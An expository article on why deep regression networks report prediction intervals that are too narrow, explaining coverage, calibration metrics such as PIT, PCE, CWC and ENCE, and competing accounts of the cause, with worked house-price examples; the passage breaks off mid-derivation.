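# Overconfidence in deep regression networks: how it is measured, why it happens, and whether it grows with network size and overfitting

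## What a regression network's interval claims, and when it is overconfident

Regression is the prediction of a number from other information, such as a house's sale price from its size, age and location. A deep regression network does this with a neural network of many layers, trained on examples that include the correct number, called the *target*. Many of these networks output only a single number, but others also output a range to show how far off the prediction may be. People act on this range. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a reliable estimate of uncertainty lets users ignore a doubtful prediction or hand it to a human expert. Often the range is too narrow, as *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) reports for networks that predict quantities from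 medical images. Researchers call this overconfidence and disagree about its cause.

Suppose a network predicts that a house will sell for 300,000 euros and reports a 90% *prediction interval* from 267,000 to 333,000. The 90% is the interval's *nominal level*, the share of targets that such intervals should contain. One sale can't show whether the level is right, so we check 100 new houses, each with its own interval. If only 71 sell for a price inside their interval, the *coverage* is 71% and the network is *overconfident*, meaning its intervals are too narrow for their nominal level. Chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall this large, because with correct 90% intervals the count would typically differ from 90 by only about three. A network whose intervals are too wide for their nominal level is *underconfident*. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei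 and colleagues, 2021) treats overconfidence as the worse fault, because users can usually tolerate an interval that is too wide.

A network's interval usually comes from a *predictive distribution*, the full probability distribution over the target that the network reports for one input. The 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile, the value below which 5% of the probability lies, to the 95% quantile. Coverage applies to a single quantile too, so 95% of new targets should fall below the predicted 95% quantile. A network is *calibrated* if this holds at every level. A calibration error summarizes the gaps between stated and actual coverage at all levels in one number, and there are several formulas for it. In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) tested networks on 57 tabular datasets and, after correcting for multiple tests,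 rejected calibration on 11 of them. Their test detects intervals that are too wide as well as too narrow, so the networks may be underconfident on some of the 11.

An interval from minus infinity to infinity covers every target but is useless, so a good predictive distribution must also be *sharp*, meaning narrow. Because coverage is an average over all inputs, a network can reach 90% overall with intervals that are too wide for small flats and too narrow for villas.

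### Three ways to get an interval out of a network

The simplest method gives every input the same spread. *Variational Variance* (2020) sets out the recipe: train the network to predict the mean by minimising squared error, then set one variance for all inputs to the average squared error on the training examples,

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(y_i-\mu(x_i)\bigr)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the target of example $i$ and $\mu(x_i)$ the prediction for it. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations. The house above has a standard deviation of 20,000 euros, hence the interval of 33,000 either way.

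Villas probably have less predictable prices than flats, though, and one variance cannot serve both. A *mean-variance network* has two outputs for each input, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Its usual training loss is the Gaussian *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which penalises a predictive distribution for giving the observed target low probability. For one example, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) writes it as

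$$-\log p(y\mid x)=\frac{\log\sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{\bigl(y-\mu(x)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\text{constant}.$$

The first term increases with the reported variance, and the second increases with the size of the error relative to that variance. For an error of 20 (in thousands of euros), leaving out the constant, a reported standard deviation of 20 gives a loss of 3.50, one of 10 gives 4.30, and one of 40 gives 3.81. The loss is lowest when the reported spread equals the actual error, and halving the spread raises the loss more than doubling it does. The training data therefore don't need to include true variances, because the variance output learns from the errors of the mean output, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. But where the error is exactly zero, the loss keeps falling as the variance shrinks, and nothing in the loss stops the variance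 from shrinking to zero (variance collapse).

*Quantile regression* does without the bell curve. The network outputs a chosen quantile $q$ directly, and training minimises the *pinball loss*. For the quantile at level $\alpha$, this is

$$\ell_\alpha(y,q)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q) & \text{if } y>q,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y\le q.\end{cases}$$

At $\alpha=0.95$, a house that sells for 10,000 euros above the predicted quantile $q$ adds 9,500 to the loss, and one that sells for 10,000 below it adds 500. This asymmetry pushes the prediction up until few targets lie above it. Raising $q$ slightly reduces the loss for each target above it at the rate $\alpha$ and increases the loss for each target below it at the rate $1-\alpha$, so the total loss is lowest when a share $\alpha$ of the targets lies below $q$. At $\alpha=0.5$ the loss is half the absolute error and the prediction is the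 median. A network that outputs the 5% and 95% quantiles gives a 90% interval.

*Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) lists several other methods, which train a network directly on the coverage and width of its intervals. In their standard form, the constant variance, the NLL and the pinball loss all set the interval's width from the errors on the training examples, but coverage depends on the errors on new examples.

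### Noise in the data and uncertainty about the fitted function

A prediction can miss for two reasons. The first is *noise*, also called data or aleatoric uncertainty, which more examples do not reduce. For instance, two identical flats in the same building may sell for different prices because one buyer was in a hurry. Valdenegro-Toro compares noise to measuring a table repeatedly with a ruler and getting a slightly different reading each time. The second is *model uncertainty*, also called epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more data or a better model. The network's estimate of the average price may be wrong, perhaps because it was trained on few sales in that district. The lecture notes give the example of a classifier trained on 100 dogs and one cat, which does badly on cats until it is trained on more of them.

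A single network's interval normally accounts only for the noise. Practitioners usually add another method to capture model uncertainty, and a common choice is an ensemble of perhaps five copies of the network trained from different random starting points. The variance of the combined prediction is the average of the five reported variances plus the variance among the five means, which represents model uncertainty.

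Leaving out model uncertainty can make the intervals much too narrow. Suppose the noise in house prices has a standard deviation of 20,000 euros and the network predicts this correctly, but its predicted means are off by a standard deviation of 24,000. The variances of independent errors add, so the errors on new houses have a standard deviation of about 31,000 (the square root of 20² + 24², in thousands). The 90% intervals then cover only about 71% of sales. The network in the opening example may therefore be overconfident even if it estimated the noise correctly.

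A mean-variance network separates the two kinds of uncertainty less cleanly than the textbook division implies. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, observe that the variance output includes all remaining prediction error, whatever its source, and treats it as noise. If the network learned its variance from errors as large as those on new data, its intervals would have about the right average width, even though calling all of that error noise would be wrong. Whether the training errors are that large depends on how closely the network has fitted the data.

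### Capacity, overfitting and interpolation

A model's *capacity* is how complicated a function it can fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe it roughly as the flexibility of a class of models in fitting any possible training sample. In neural networks it increases with the number of weights, and experimenters vary it by making networks wider or deeper.

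Polynomials fitted to ten noisy points show how training error and test error (the error on new examples) change with a model's capacity, measured here by the polynomial's degree. A straight line misses most of the points, and both errors are high. As the degree rises, the training error falls steadily, and at degree nine the polynomial can pass through all ten points. The test error also falls at first, while the curve fits the real pattern, but rises once the curve starts to fit the noise. *Overfitting* is this fitting of noise, which makes the training errors smaller than the errors on new data. *Interpolation* is its end point, where the model reproduces every training target exactly, noise included.

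Twenty years ago, most textbooks would have ended the graph there. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount that in 2019 Belkin and colleagues extended it to models with far more capacity than interpolation requires and found that test error fell again, in some cases below its earlier minimum. This is called double descent. Interpolation that does little or no harm to the accuracy of predictions on new data is called *benign overfitting*. Sterkenburg and colleagues avoid the term because it sounds like a contradiction to the many people who take "overfitting" to mean poor predictions on new data. Under the narrower meaning given above, it is not a contradiction, because a model can fit the noise and still predict well.

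A network that fits noisy training data exactly can still predict well if the noise bends the function only very close to each training point, so that new inputs seldom land where the function is distorted. In the strict theoretical sense, which Barzilai and Shamir (2026) also use in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, overfitting is benign only if the excess error over the best possible predictor shrinks to zero as the data grow. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, checked this by training a large image classifier to interpolate pictures of animals and vehicles after flipping some of the labels. More flipped labels led to more test errors, and the excess did not vanish with more training images. They call such overfitting "tempered". For deep networks trained until they interpolate, "benign" is therefore slightly generous,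 but much more accurate than "catastrophic".

A network can predict almost as well as possible and still give intervals that are too narrow. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, describes networks whose test error is close to the best achievable but much larger than their training error. The constant-variance recipe sets the interval's width from the training errors, so it underestimates the test error of these networks, and with full interpolation the width is zero. Curth (2024) calculates the error that such an interval misses in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*. For a house in the training set, an interpolating model predicts the old sale price, noise included. A new sale of the same house has its own noise, so the expected squared error is twice the noise variance, whatever the model's size. If the noise has a standard deviation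 of 20,000 euros, the typical error is about 28,000 euros, while the training error is zero.

### Three accounts of the cause

According to the overfitting account, networks are overconfident because they have enough capacity to fit the noise in their training data, and so underestimate their errors. According to the estimation-error account, which rests on the work of Bai and colleagues, any model fitted to limited data gets its quantiles slightly wrong, which typically makes coverage too low even when the model is small and has the right form. According to the noise-level account, networks are overconfident because they learn the size of the noise from data they have already fitted, where little error remains. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, and Jordahn and colleagues describe this mechanism.

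All three explanations could apply to the same network, and under each of them training errors are a poor guide. They differ on whether overconfidence grows with network size. The overfitting account implies that it should. Under the estimation-error account, small models should also be somewhat overconfident, and overconfidence should increase as the number of parameters rises relative to the number of examples. Under the noise-level account, size matters mainly because a bigger network can fit its training targets more closely.

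The two groups also disagree on whether the intervals can be repaired while the overfitting remains. Jordahn and colleagues leave the mean predictions unchanged and learn the variance from *held-out data*, examples not used to fit the mean. Wong-Toi and colleagues penalise both the mean and the variance during training, because they argue that penalising only one leaves the problem without a stable solution.

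Researchers still disagree about how far findings on classifiers, networks that choose among categories, apply to regression. They have studied the calibration of classifiers far more, and much of the belief that bigger networks are more overconfident comes from that work. But a classifier's choice and its confidence come from the same output, whereas a mean-variance network has a separate output for the spread, so the spread can shrink while the predicted mean stays the same.

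## How regression calibration error is measured

The three accounts all concern the gap between a network's stated coverage and its actual coverage on new data. Researchers measure this gap in several ways, which can give different results for the same network. Most of these methods start from one quantity, calculated separately for each new example.

### The probability integral transform and the reliability diagram

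Take the house with a predicted price of 300,000 euros and a reported standard deviation of 20,000, and suppose that it sells for 320,000. That is one standard deviation above the prediction, and a bell curve puts 84% of its probability at or below that point. The sale's *probability integral transform* (PIT) is therefore 0.84. In general it is

$$Z=F(y\mid x),$$

where $F(\cdot\mid x)$ is the predicted cumulative distribution for input $x$, so $Z$ is the probability that the network gave to a target no greater than the observed $y$. A villa with a predicted price of 900,000 and a standard deviation of 60,000 that sells for 960,000 also has a PIT of 0.84. The transform puts cheap and expensive houses on one scale from 0 to 1.

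For a calibrated network, the PIT values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The PIT is at most 0.9 exactly when the target is at or below the predicted 90% quantile, which happens for 90% of targets under calibration. The same holds at every level $\alpha$, so $\Pr(Z\le\alpha)=\alpha$, which defines the uniform distribution. The converse also holds, as Dheur and Ben Taieb note, so calibration can be tested by checking whether the PIT values of new examples are uniform. If they are, a tenth should lie below 0.1 and a tenth above 0.9. If the errors are normally distributed and the network reports half the true standard deviation, 26% lie in each of these ranges, while if it reports twice the true standard deviation, only about 0.5% do.

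The *reliability diagram* shows the same information as a curve. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, choose levels $p_1,\dots,p_m$ between 0 and 1 and calculate for each the observed frequency

$$\hat p_j=\frac{\text{number of test examples with } F(y\mid x)\le p_j}{\text{number of test examples}}.$$

They then plot $\hat p_j$ against $p_j$. If the network is calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal. If it is overconfident, too many targets fall below the low quantiles and too few below the high ones, so the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. If its intervals are too wide, the curve starts below the diagonal and ends above it, in an S-shape that is steep in the middle. If the network predicts prices that are too high throughout, the whole curve lies above the diagonal. Kuleshov and colleagues advise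 drawing the diagram on data that was not used to train the network or to adjust its intervals afterwards.

Some diagrams, such as the one in Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, use central intervals instead of single quantiles. They plot each interval's coverage against its nominal level, so an overconfident network's curve lies below the diagonal everywhere. A curve below the diagonal means something different in a single-quantile diagram, so readers need to check which kind they are looking at.

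### One number for all the gaps

Comparing dozens of networks by eye is impractical, so Kuleshov and colleagues reduce the diagram to a weighted sum of squared gaps:

$$\text{cal}=\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,(p_j-\hat p_j)^2 .$$

They set every weight $w_j$ to 1 in their experiments, and mention the alternative of giving less weight to levels that few targets fall below. The best possible score is zero.

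Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve and the predicted means are right. One network reports a standard deviation half the true one, and another reports one twice the true one. For the network with half the spread, the predicted 90% quantile lies 1.28 reported standard deviations above the mean. That is only 0.64 true standard deviations, and 73.9% of targets fall below it. The other levels work the same way:

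| Nominal level | Observed frequency, half the true spread | Squared gap | Observed frequency, twice the true spread | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.261 | 0.0259 | 0.005 | 0.0090 |
| 0.3 | 0.397 | 0.0093 | 0.147 | 0.0234 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.603 | 0.0093 | 0.853 | 0.0234 |
| 0.9 | 0.739 | 0.0259 | 0.995 | 0.0090 |
| Sum | | 0.070 | | 0.065 |

The two networks have nearly equal scores, but the first is overconfident and the second is underconfident. The first network's 90% intervals cover about 59% of targets, and the second's cover about 99.9%. The score doesn't distinguish these errors because squaring removes the sign of each gap.

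A wrong mean can also produce the same score. If a network's standard deviation is correct but its predicted means are all 0.4 standard deviations too high, the score is 0.073, and its 90% intervals still cover 87% of the true values.

Calibration error rises whether a network's intervals are too narrow or too wide, so a rise with network size does not prove that larger networks are more overconfident. *It Is Likely That Your Loss Should Be a Likelihood* (Hamilton, Shelhamer and Freeman, 2020) plots calibration error against layer size and interprets the rise as growing overconfidence. In the same paper, calibration error on a crime dataset rose from 0.018 to 0.146 when the network predicted its own spread, which could mean that the intervals became much too narrow or much too wide.

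If the predicted medians are right, intervals that are too wide can raise the sum at these five levels to at most 0.20, whereas intervals that shrink to nothing raise it to 0.40. A sum above 0.20 therefore means that some intervals are too narrow, but a lower sum doesn't show whether they are too narrow or too wide.

The size of the score also depends on how many levels the researcher picks. With nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, the network with half the spread scores 0.113 instead of 0.070, though nothing about it has changed. Dividing by the number of levels removes most of this effect, and many researchers also replace the squares with absolute values. Dheur and Ben Taieb use this mean absolute version, which they call the probabilistic calibration error:

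$$\text{PCE}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lvert p_j-\hat p_j\rvert .$$

It is easier to interpret because it is the average gap between the stated and observed frequencies. In the example, it is 0.103 when the predicted spread is half the true spread and 0.099 when the predicted spread is twice the true spread, or about ten percentage points in both cases. It doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident either.

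### Coverage together with width

The most direct evidence of overconfidence is coverage, the share of targets that fall inside a predicted interval. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, a 2026 paper, checks the intervals within one, two and three reported standard deviations of the prediction. If the errors are Gaussian, these should cover 68%, 95% and 99.7% of targets. A network that reports half the true standard deviation would cover only 38%, 68% and 87%.

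A report of coverage should include the average interval width. In the house example, the correct 90% interval is about 66,000 euros wide. The overconfident network's interval is 33,000 euros wide and covers 59% of the true values, while the underconfident network's is 132,000 euros wide and covers 99.9%. Among networks with the right coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals is the most useful. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) recommends checking calibration first and then ranking by width.

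The *coverage width-based criterion* (CWC), which Khosravi and colleagues proposed in 2011, merges the two into one number:

$$\text{CWC}=W\cdot\Bigl(1+\mathbb 1\{C<\lambda\}\,e^{-\eta\,(C-\lambda)}\Bigr).$$

Here $W$ is the average interval width divided by the range of the target, $C$ is the coverage, $\lambda$ is the nominal level and $\eta$ is a penalty parameter, set to 50 in the original proposal. The indicator $\mathbb 1\{C<\lambda\}$ is 1 if coverage falls short of the nominal level and 0 otherwise. When coverage is sufficient, the criterion equals $W$. When it falls short, $W$ is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the shortfall. For a nominal level of 90% and coverage of 59%, this factor is more than five million.

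Unlike the sum of squared gaps, the CWC treats the two directions of miscalibration very differently, but its penalty rises abruptly. A calibrated network tested on 100 houses will fairly often cover 87 or fewer by chance, and at 87 the multiplier is already 5.5. The formula also gives its best possible value, zero, to intervals of zero width, which complete variance collapse produces. In practice, only a width of exactly zero escapes the penalty, because the formula multiplies the width of very narrow intervals by an enormous number.

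### Why a perfectly calibrated network scores above zero

Even if a 90% quantile is correct, the share of 100 new houses that sell below it varies by chance, as the interval counts did in the opening example. Because the gaps are squared or converted to absolute values, chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. For $n$ independent test examples, the expected squared gap of a calibrated network at level $p$ is $p(1-p)/n$. Summed over the five levels in the example, this is $0.85/n$, or 0.0085 for 100 houses and 0.00085 for 1,000.

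Kuleshov and colleagues tested on a quarter of each dataset, which is about 48 examples for their smallest dataset of 194. With so few examples, a perfectly calibrated network would score about 0.018 on average at these five levels, a quarter of the score of the network whose intervals are half as wide as they should be.

For a calibrated network, the mean absolute version falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of test examples. It averages about 0.032 on 100 examples and 0.010 on 1,000. The smallest of Dheur and Ben Taieb's 57 datasets has 135 examples, and they kept a tenth for testing. With 13 or 14 test examples, even a calibrated network would score about 0.09, and it would be hard to distinguish from a network that reports half the true spread.

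Dheur and Ben Taieb therefore simulated what a perfectly calibrated model would score and plotted that beside each network's result. To test a network for miscalibration, they simulated 10,000 scores under perfect calibration and counted how many were at least as large as the network's score. The 11 rejections in the previous section come from this test, at a threshold of 0.01. The 90% consistency bands on their reliability diagrams show how far a calibrated model's curve is likely to stray from the diagonal on a test set of that size.

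Measured calibration error can also be biased upward for models that predict risks. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) reports a raw calibration error of 0.055 for one such model, but a perfectly calibrated model would have scored 0.043 on a sample of the same size. The paper's correction lowers the estimate to 0.038.

This floor is the same for every network evaluated on one test set, so it can't create a trend with network size. It does distort comparisons between datasets, and it makes small differences between well-calibrated networks almost meaningless.

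### What an average over all inputs hides

A network can be perfectly calibrated and still be of no use to a house buyer. For example, a network could ignore the size, age and location of every house and always predict the distribution of all prices in the city. If those prices follow a bell curve with a mean of 300,000 euros and a standard deviation of 100,000, its 90% interval runs from about 135,000 to 465,000 euros for every home. Ninety percent of sales fall inside that interval, and every other interval also contains its stated share of sales. Kuleshov and colleagues point out this problem and propose reporting sharpness, measured as the average variance of the predictive distributions, alongside calibration error. This network would do badly on sharpness.

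Sharpness does not reveal uneven coverage, as in the earlier example of flats and villas. Suppose that half of all sales are flats, whose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10,000 euros, and half are villas, with a standard deviation of 30,000. A network that predicts the correct mean and gives every home an interval of 38,400 euros either side of it covers practically all the flats and 80% of the villas. Overall coverage is 90%, as intended, but 20% of villa prices fall outside the interval, twice the intended rate.

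*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives a more troubling example, in which the reported uncertainty is random. Every target comes from a standard normal distribution. For each input, the network reports a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with much heavier tails, centred on zero. Its scale is the absolute value of another standard normal number, drawn independently of the input and the target. The PIT depends only on the target divided by this scale. That ratio follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so the PIT values are exactly uniform. The network is perfectly calibrated at every confidence level, although its intervals contain no information about which targets are harder to predict.

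Levi and colleagues also tested this on 50,000 generated examples whose true standard deviation equals the input, which ranges from 0.1 to 1. They had a trained network report random standard deviations, then adjusted its quantiles by the method of Kuleshov and colleagues. The network passed the coverage test, even though its reported standard deviations were still unrelated to the true ones.

### Comparing predicted and actual error within bins

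Levi and colleagues concluded that the definition itself was at fault. Under their alternative, a network is calibrated if, among all examples for which it reports a variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error equals $\sigma^2$. Real networks seldom report exactly the same variance twice, so in practice they sort the test examples by reported standard deviation and cut the sorted list into $N$ bins of equal size. For each bin $j$ they calculate the root mean variance, RMV, which is the error the network predicted, and the root mean squared error, RMSE, which is the error it made. The *expected normalized calibration error* (ENCE) is the average relative difference:

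$$\text{ENCE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\lvert \text{RMV}(j)-\text{RMSE}(j)\rvert}{\text{RMV}(j)} .$$

Plotting RMSE against RMV for each bin gives another diagram, also called a reliability diagram. Points above the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because the actual error exceeds the predicted error. The random uncertainties in the experiment fail this test, because examples with larger predicted errors don't have larger actual errors.

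The absolute value again hides whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, but overconfidence raises the score more than underconfidence by the same factor. Predicting half the true spread gives an ENCE of 100%, because the difference is as large as the prediction, while predicting twice the true spread gives 50%. An ENCE of 50% can therefore mean that the intervals are twice as wide as they should be or a third too narrow. Intervals that are too wide can't raise ENCE above 100%, so a higher value means that at least some bins are overconfident.

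A simple way to keep the direction is to divide each error by the reported standard deviation, which gives a *z-score*, and to average the squares. A calibrated network scores 1. Values above 1 mean that errors are larger than reported, and values below 1 that they are smaller. For the three faulty networks, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Half the true spread | Twice the true spread | Mean off by 0.4 standard deviations |
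|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared gaps, five levels | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Mean absolute gap, five levels | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.114 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 59% | 99.9% | 87% |
| Width relative to the correct interval | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| ENCE | 100% | 50% | 8% |
| Mean squared z-score | 4 | 0.25 | 1.16 |

Levi and colleagues acknowledge that ENCE gives a score of zero to a network that reports the same standard deviation for every input, equal to its overall error, so it would again miss the miscalibration in the flats and villas example. They recommend also reporting the *coefficient of variation* of the predicted standard deviations, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. This shows how much the reported uncertainty varies between inputs, but not whether it is higher for the inputs with larger errors. Sorting inputs by reported uncertainty can only reveal faults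 that are related to it, so *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* advises checking calibration separately in subgroups of the inputs.

Papers use similar names for different formulas. Kuleshov and colleagues call their sum of squared gaps the "calibration error", while the paper on hyperspherical confidence mapping uses "regression expected calibration error" for a score that sorts examples into bins by uncertainty, which is closer to expected normalized calibration error (ENCE). Depending on the formula and the test set, a score of 0.05 can be nearly as bad as that of a network that predicts half the true spread, or about what a calibrated network would get by chance.

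### The 2025 comparison of metrics

With many measures available, researchers can choose one that makes their method look good. To examine how much the choice matters, Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2025) compared 13 measures on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*. For each dataset, they trained an ensemble of five small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and tested it on the 30% of examples held out of training. They divided each measure by its average over the datasets, because the measures have different scales, and checked whether the measures ranked the datasets in the same order.

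The measures fell into two internally consistent groups, plus a few that fitted neither. One group contained the negative log-likelihood, the pinball loss and the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which measures the distance between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the observed target. These are *proper scoring rules*, so a network gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) explains that such rules reward calibration and sharpness together. The other group contained the sum of squared gaps and two more measures based on coverage at several levels. On the first real dataset, the ensemble was rated highly reliable under the scoring rules but received the worst rating under the coverage measures. The measures fell into the same groups on the synthetic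 datasets, which had no noise.

Part of this conflict is to be expected. The group of scoring rules also included the RMSE, which measures accuracy and ignores the reported uncertainty. Measures that rank datasets in the same order as the RMSE probably reflect mostly how predictable each target is. A coverage measure shouldn't be expected to give the same ranking, because a network can be overconfident or calibrated whether or not it is accurate.

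The comparison before and after recalibration is harder to explain away. Recalibration adjusts a trained network's intervals using held-out data. The comparison covered four recalibration methods and counted a change in a measure only if it exceeded 3%. For nearly every dataset and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse, so most of these results could have been reported as either a success or a failure.

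These results don't show which measure is right, because the true uncertainty in real data is unknown. Wibbeke and colleagues therefore made predictions that were calibrated by construction, drawing each one from a Gaussian centred on the true target from a real dataset, with a known standard deviation that varied between examples. They then distorted these predictions in four ways: they shrank all the standard deviations by 10%, scaled them by factors varying from 0.9 to 1.1, scaled all the means by 0.9, or distorted means and standard deviations together in opposite directions. A good measure should report worse calibration after each distortion.

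The coverage measures consistently detected the uniform 10% shrinkage, but about half of them rated the predictions with both distortions as improved. The scoring rules mostly missed the shrinkage, and all except the NLL rated the predictions with scaled means as better. CWC, ENCE and a close relative of ENCE that compares squared errors with variances detected the distortions in nearly all datasets and scenarios. In 100 repetitions of the test with the combined distortion, CWC was the most stable measure. The study still recommends ENCE for general use, because CWC uses only one nominal level and depends on the penalty $\eta$. An earlier comparison, by Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues in 2024, favoured the sum of squared gaps, but it covered only four measures and four synthetic datasets.

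The 3% rule probably disadvantaged the scoring rules. Even a perfect forecast has a CRPS well above zero, because the targets are noisy. For Gaussian errors, a standard deviation 10% too small raises the expected CRPS by only about 0.3%, well below the 3% threshold. The same error raises ENCE from near zero to 11%. The test is useful for showing that ENCE responds clearly to moderate damage, but it doesn't show that CRPS ranks forecasts wrongly.

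Test set size also mattered. Detection was least reliable on the datasets with fewer than 200 examples, and the paper recommends at least 500 to 1,000, with roughly 100 in each bin.

### Objections to ENCE

ENCE requires choosing the number of bins, although Wibbeke and colleagues say they prefer it partly because it has no settings to choose. They used 10 bins and saw no substantial change when they repeated the analysis with 7 and 15.

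Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, had already shown in simulations that ENCE grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins when predictions are perfectly calibrated. With 5,000 examples and 36 bins, ENCE was about 5%, although the true calibration error was zero. This comes from the chance variation described above. More bins mean fewer examples in each, so the RMSE in each bin varies more, and the absolute values turn that variation into apparent error. For Gaussian errors, the ENCE of perfectly calibrated predictions is roughly $\sqrt{N/(\pi M)}$, where $N$ is the number of bins and $M$ the number of test examples. With ten bins, this is about 2.5% on 5,000 examples, 5.6% on 1,000 and 18% on 100.

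For clearly miscalibrated predictions the effect disappears, because the differences in all the bins then have the same sign and their average measures a real bias. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) makes the same distinction, which largely reconciles Pernot's findings with the benchmark. Wibbeke and colleagues tested whether ENCE detects damage of around 10% on reasonably large test sets, and its critics agree that it works there. Using ENCE to decide whether a network is calibrated at all is a problem, because the score of a perfectly calibrated network depends on the data and the bins. There is therefore no fixed value to compare the score with, as *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024) also points out.

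Pernot's remedy is to calculate ENCE with many different numbers of bins, plot the results against the square root of the number of bins, and extend a fitted line back to zero. If the predictions are calibrated, ENCE at that point should be zero, within the margin of error. He tried this on 13,885 predictions of molecular energies, for which the original researchers had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. The line gave an ENCE of 1.9% at zero, so the predictions were miscalibrated, but by less than half as much as the published figure suggested. He argues that comparisons between networks should at least use identical bins. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) follows this advice, using 15 bins for every method, and repeats his warnings about bin numbers and outliers.

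Pernot's other main objection concerns outliers. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) compared two measures of average calibration that should agree in theory. One is the relative difference between RMV and RMSE over the whole test set, which is ENCE with a single bin and the sign kept. The other is the mean squared z-score. They led to different verdicts on five of nine published sets of predictions of chemical and physical properties. In one set, the relative difference was 5.5% in the direction of underconfidence but not significantly different from zero, while the mean squared z-score was 1.23, which means significant overconfidence.

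A few very large reported uncertainties caused much of the conflict. They inflate the average variance and make the whole set look underconfident, but they contribute almost nothing to the mean squared z-score, because each one only makes its own z-score small. In that set and two others, removing the 5% of predictions with the largest uncertainties brought the two measures closer together. Pernot recommends the mean squared z-score, though he found that it also becomes unreliable when a few errors are extreme. ENCE bins predictions by uncertainty, which confines the largest uncertainties to one or two bins, but extreme errors can fall in any bin, so he expects them to distort ENCE too.

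## The view that overconfidence is a symptom of overfitting

According to the overfitting account, a network's stated coverage differs from its actual coverage because fitting the noise in the training data shrinks its training errors but not its errors on new examples. Researchers give a similar explanation for classifiers. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) links poor calibration to high-capacity networks that overfit.

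### How fitting the noise narrows the interval

Take a network that reports one variance $\sigma^2$ for every input. Averaged over the training examples and without the constant, its Gaussian NLL is

$$\frac{\log\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{S}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $S$ is the mean squared training error. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives $\sigma^2=S$, so the constant-variance recipe is also the best choice under the NLL.

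Greater capacity makes $S$ smaller. A wide network can represent every function that a narrower one can, so its lowest possible training error is no higher. However, the typical error on new examples can't fall below the noise level. If the noise in house prices has a standard deviation of 20,000 euros, the intervals must be too narrow once the typical training error falls below 20,000. At a training error of 10,000, half the noise level, nominal 90% intervals reach at most the 59% coverage calculated earlier, even if every predicted mean is exactly right.

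*Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* extends the argument to networks that predict a separate variance for each input. A network that fits its training targets closely has small squared errors on them, so it learns to predict small variances and does the same for new inputs.

Using an ensemble does not necessarily prevent this. An ensemble adds the disagreement among its members to the reported variance, but members that closely fit the same noisy targets also agree with each other near those targets. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) demonstrates this with a complex network trained on only seven data points, without any penalty to limit overfitting. The standard ensemble's confidence intervals had almost no width at the data points. When the networks were retrained on new targets, each fitted different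 noise, so the intervals there widened. This remedy also fails when the reported variance is close to zero.

### Least squares with 100, 500 and 900 parameters

Least squares predicts the target as a weighted sum of $p$ input features and chooses the weights that minimise the squared training error. It has no layers, but its errors follow simple formulas, so the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose we fit it to 1,000 house sales. The features are independent and normally distributed, and the true price is a weighted sum of them plus noise with a standard deviation of 20,000 euros.

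The 1,000 noise values are the coordinates of one point in a space of $n=1{,}000$ dimensions. A fit with $p$ weights reproduces whatever part of the noise lies in a subspace of $p$ dimensions. Because the noise spreads evenly over all directions, the fit removes a share $p/n$ of its squared size, and the expected mean squared training error is

$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right).$$

The noise that the fit has reproduced also distorts the weights, which makes the predictions for new houses worse. The expected squared error on a new house is

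$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{1-p/n}.$$

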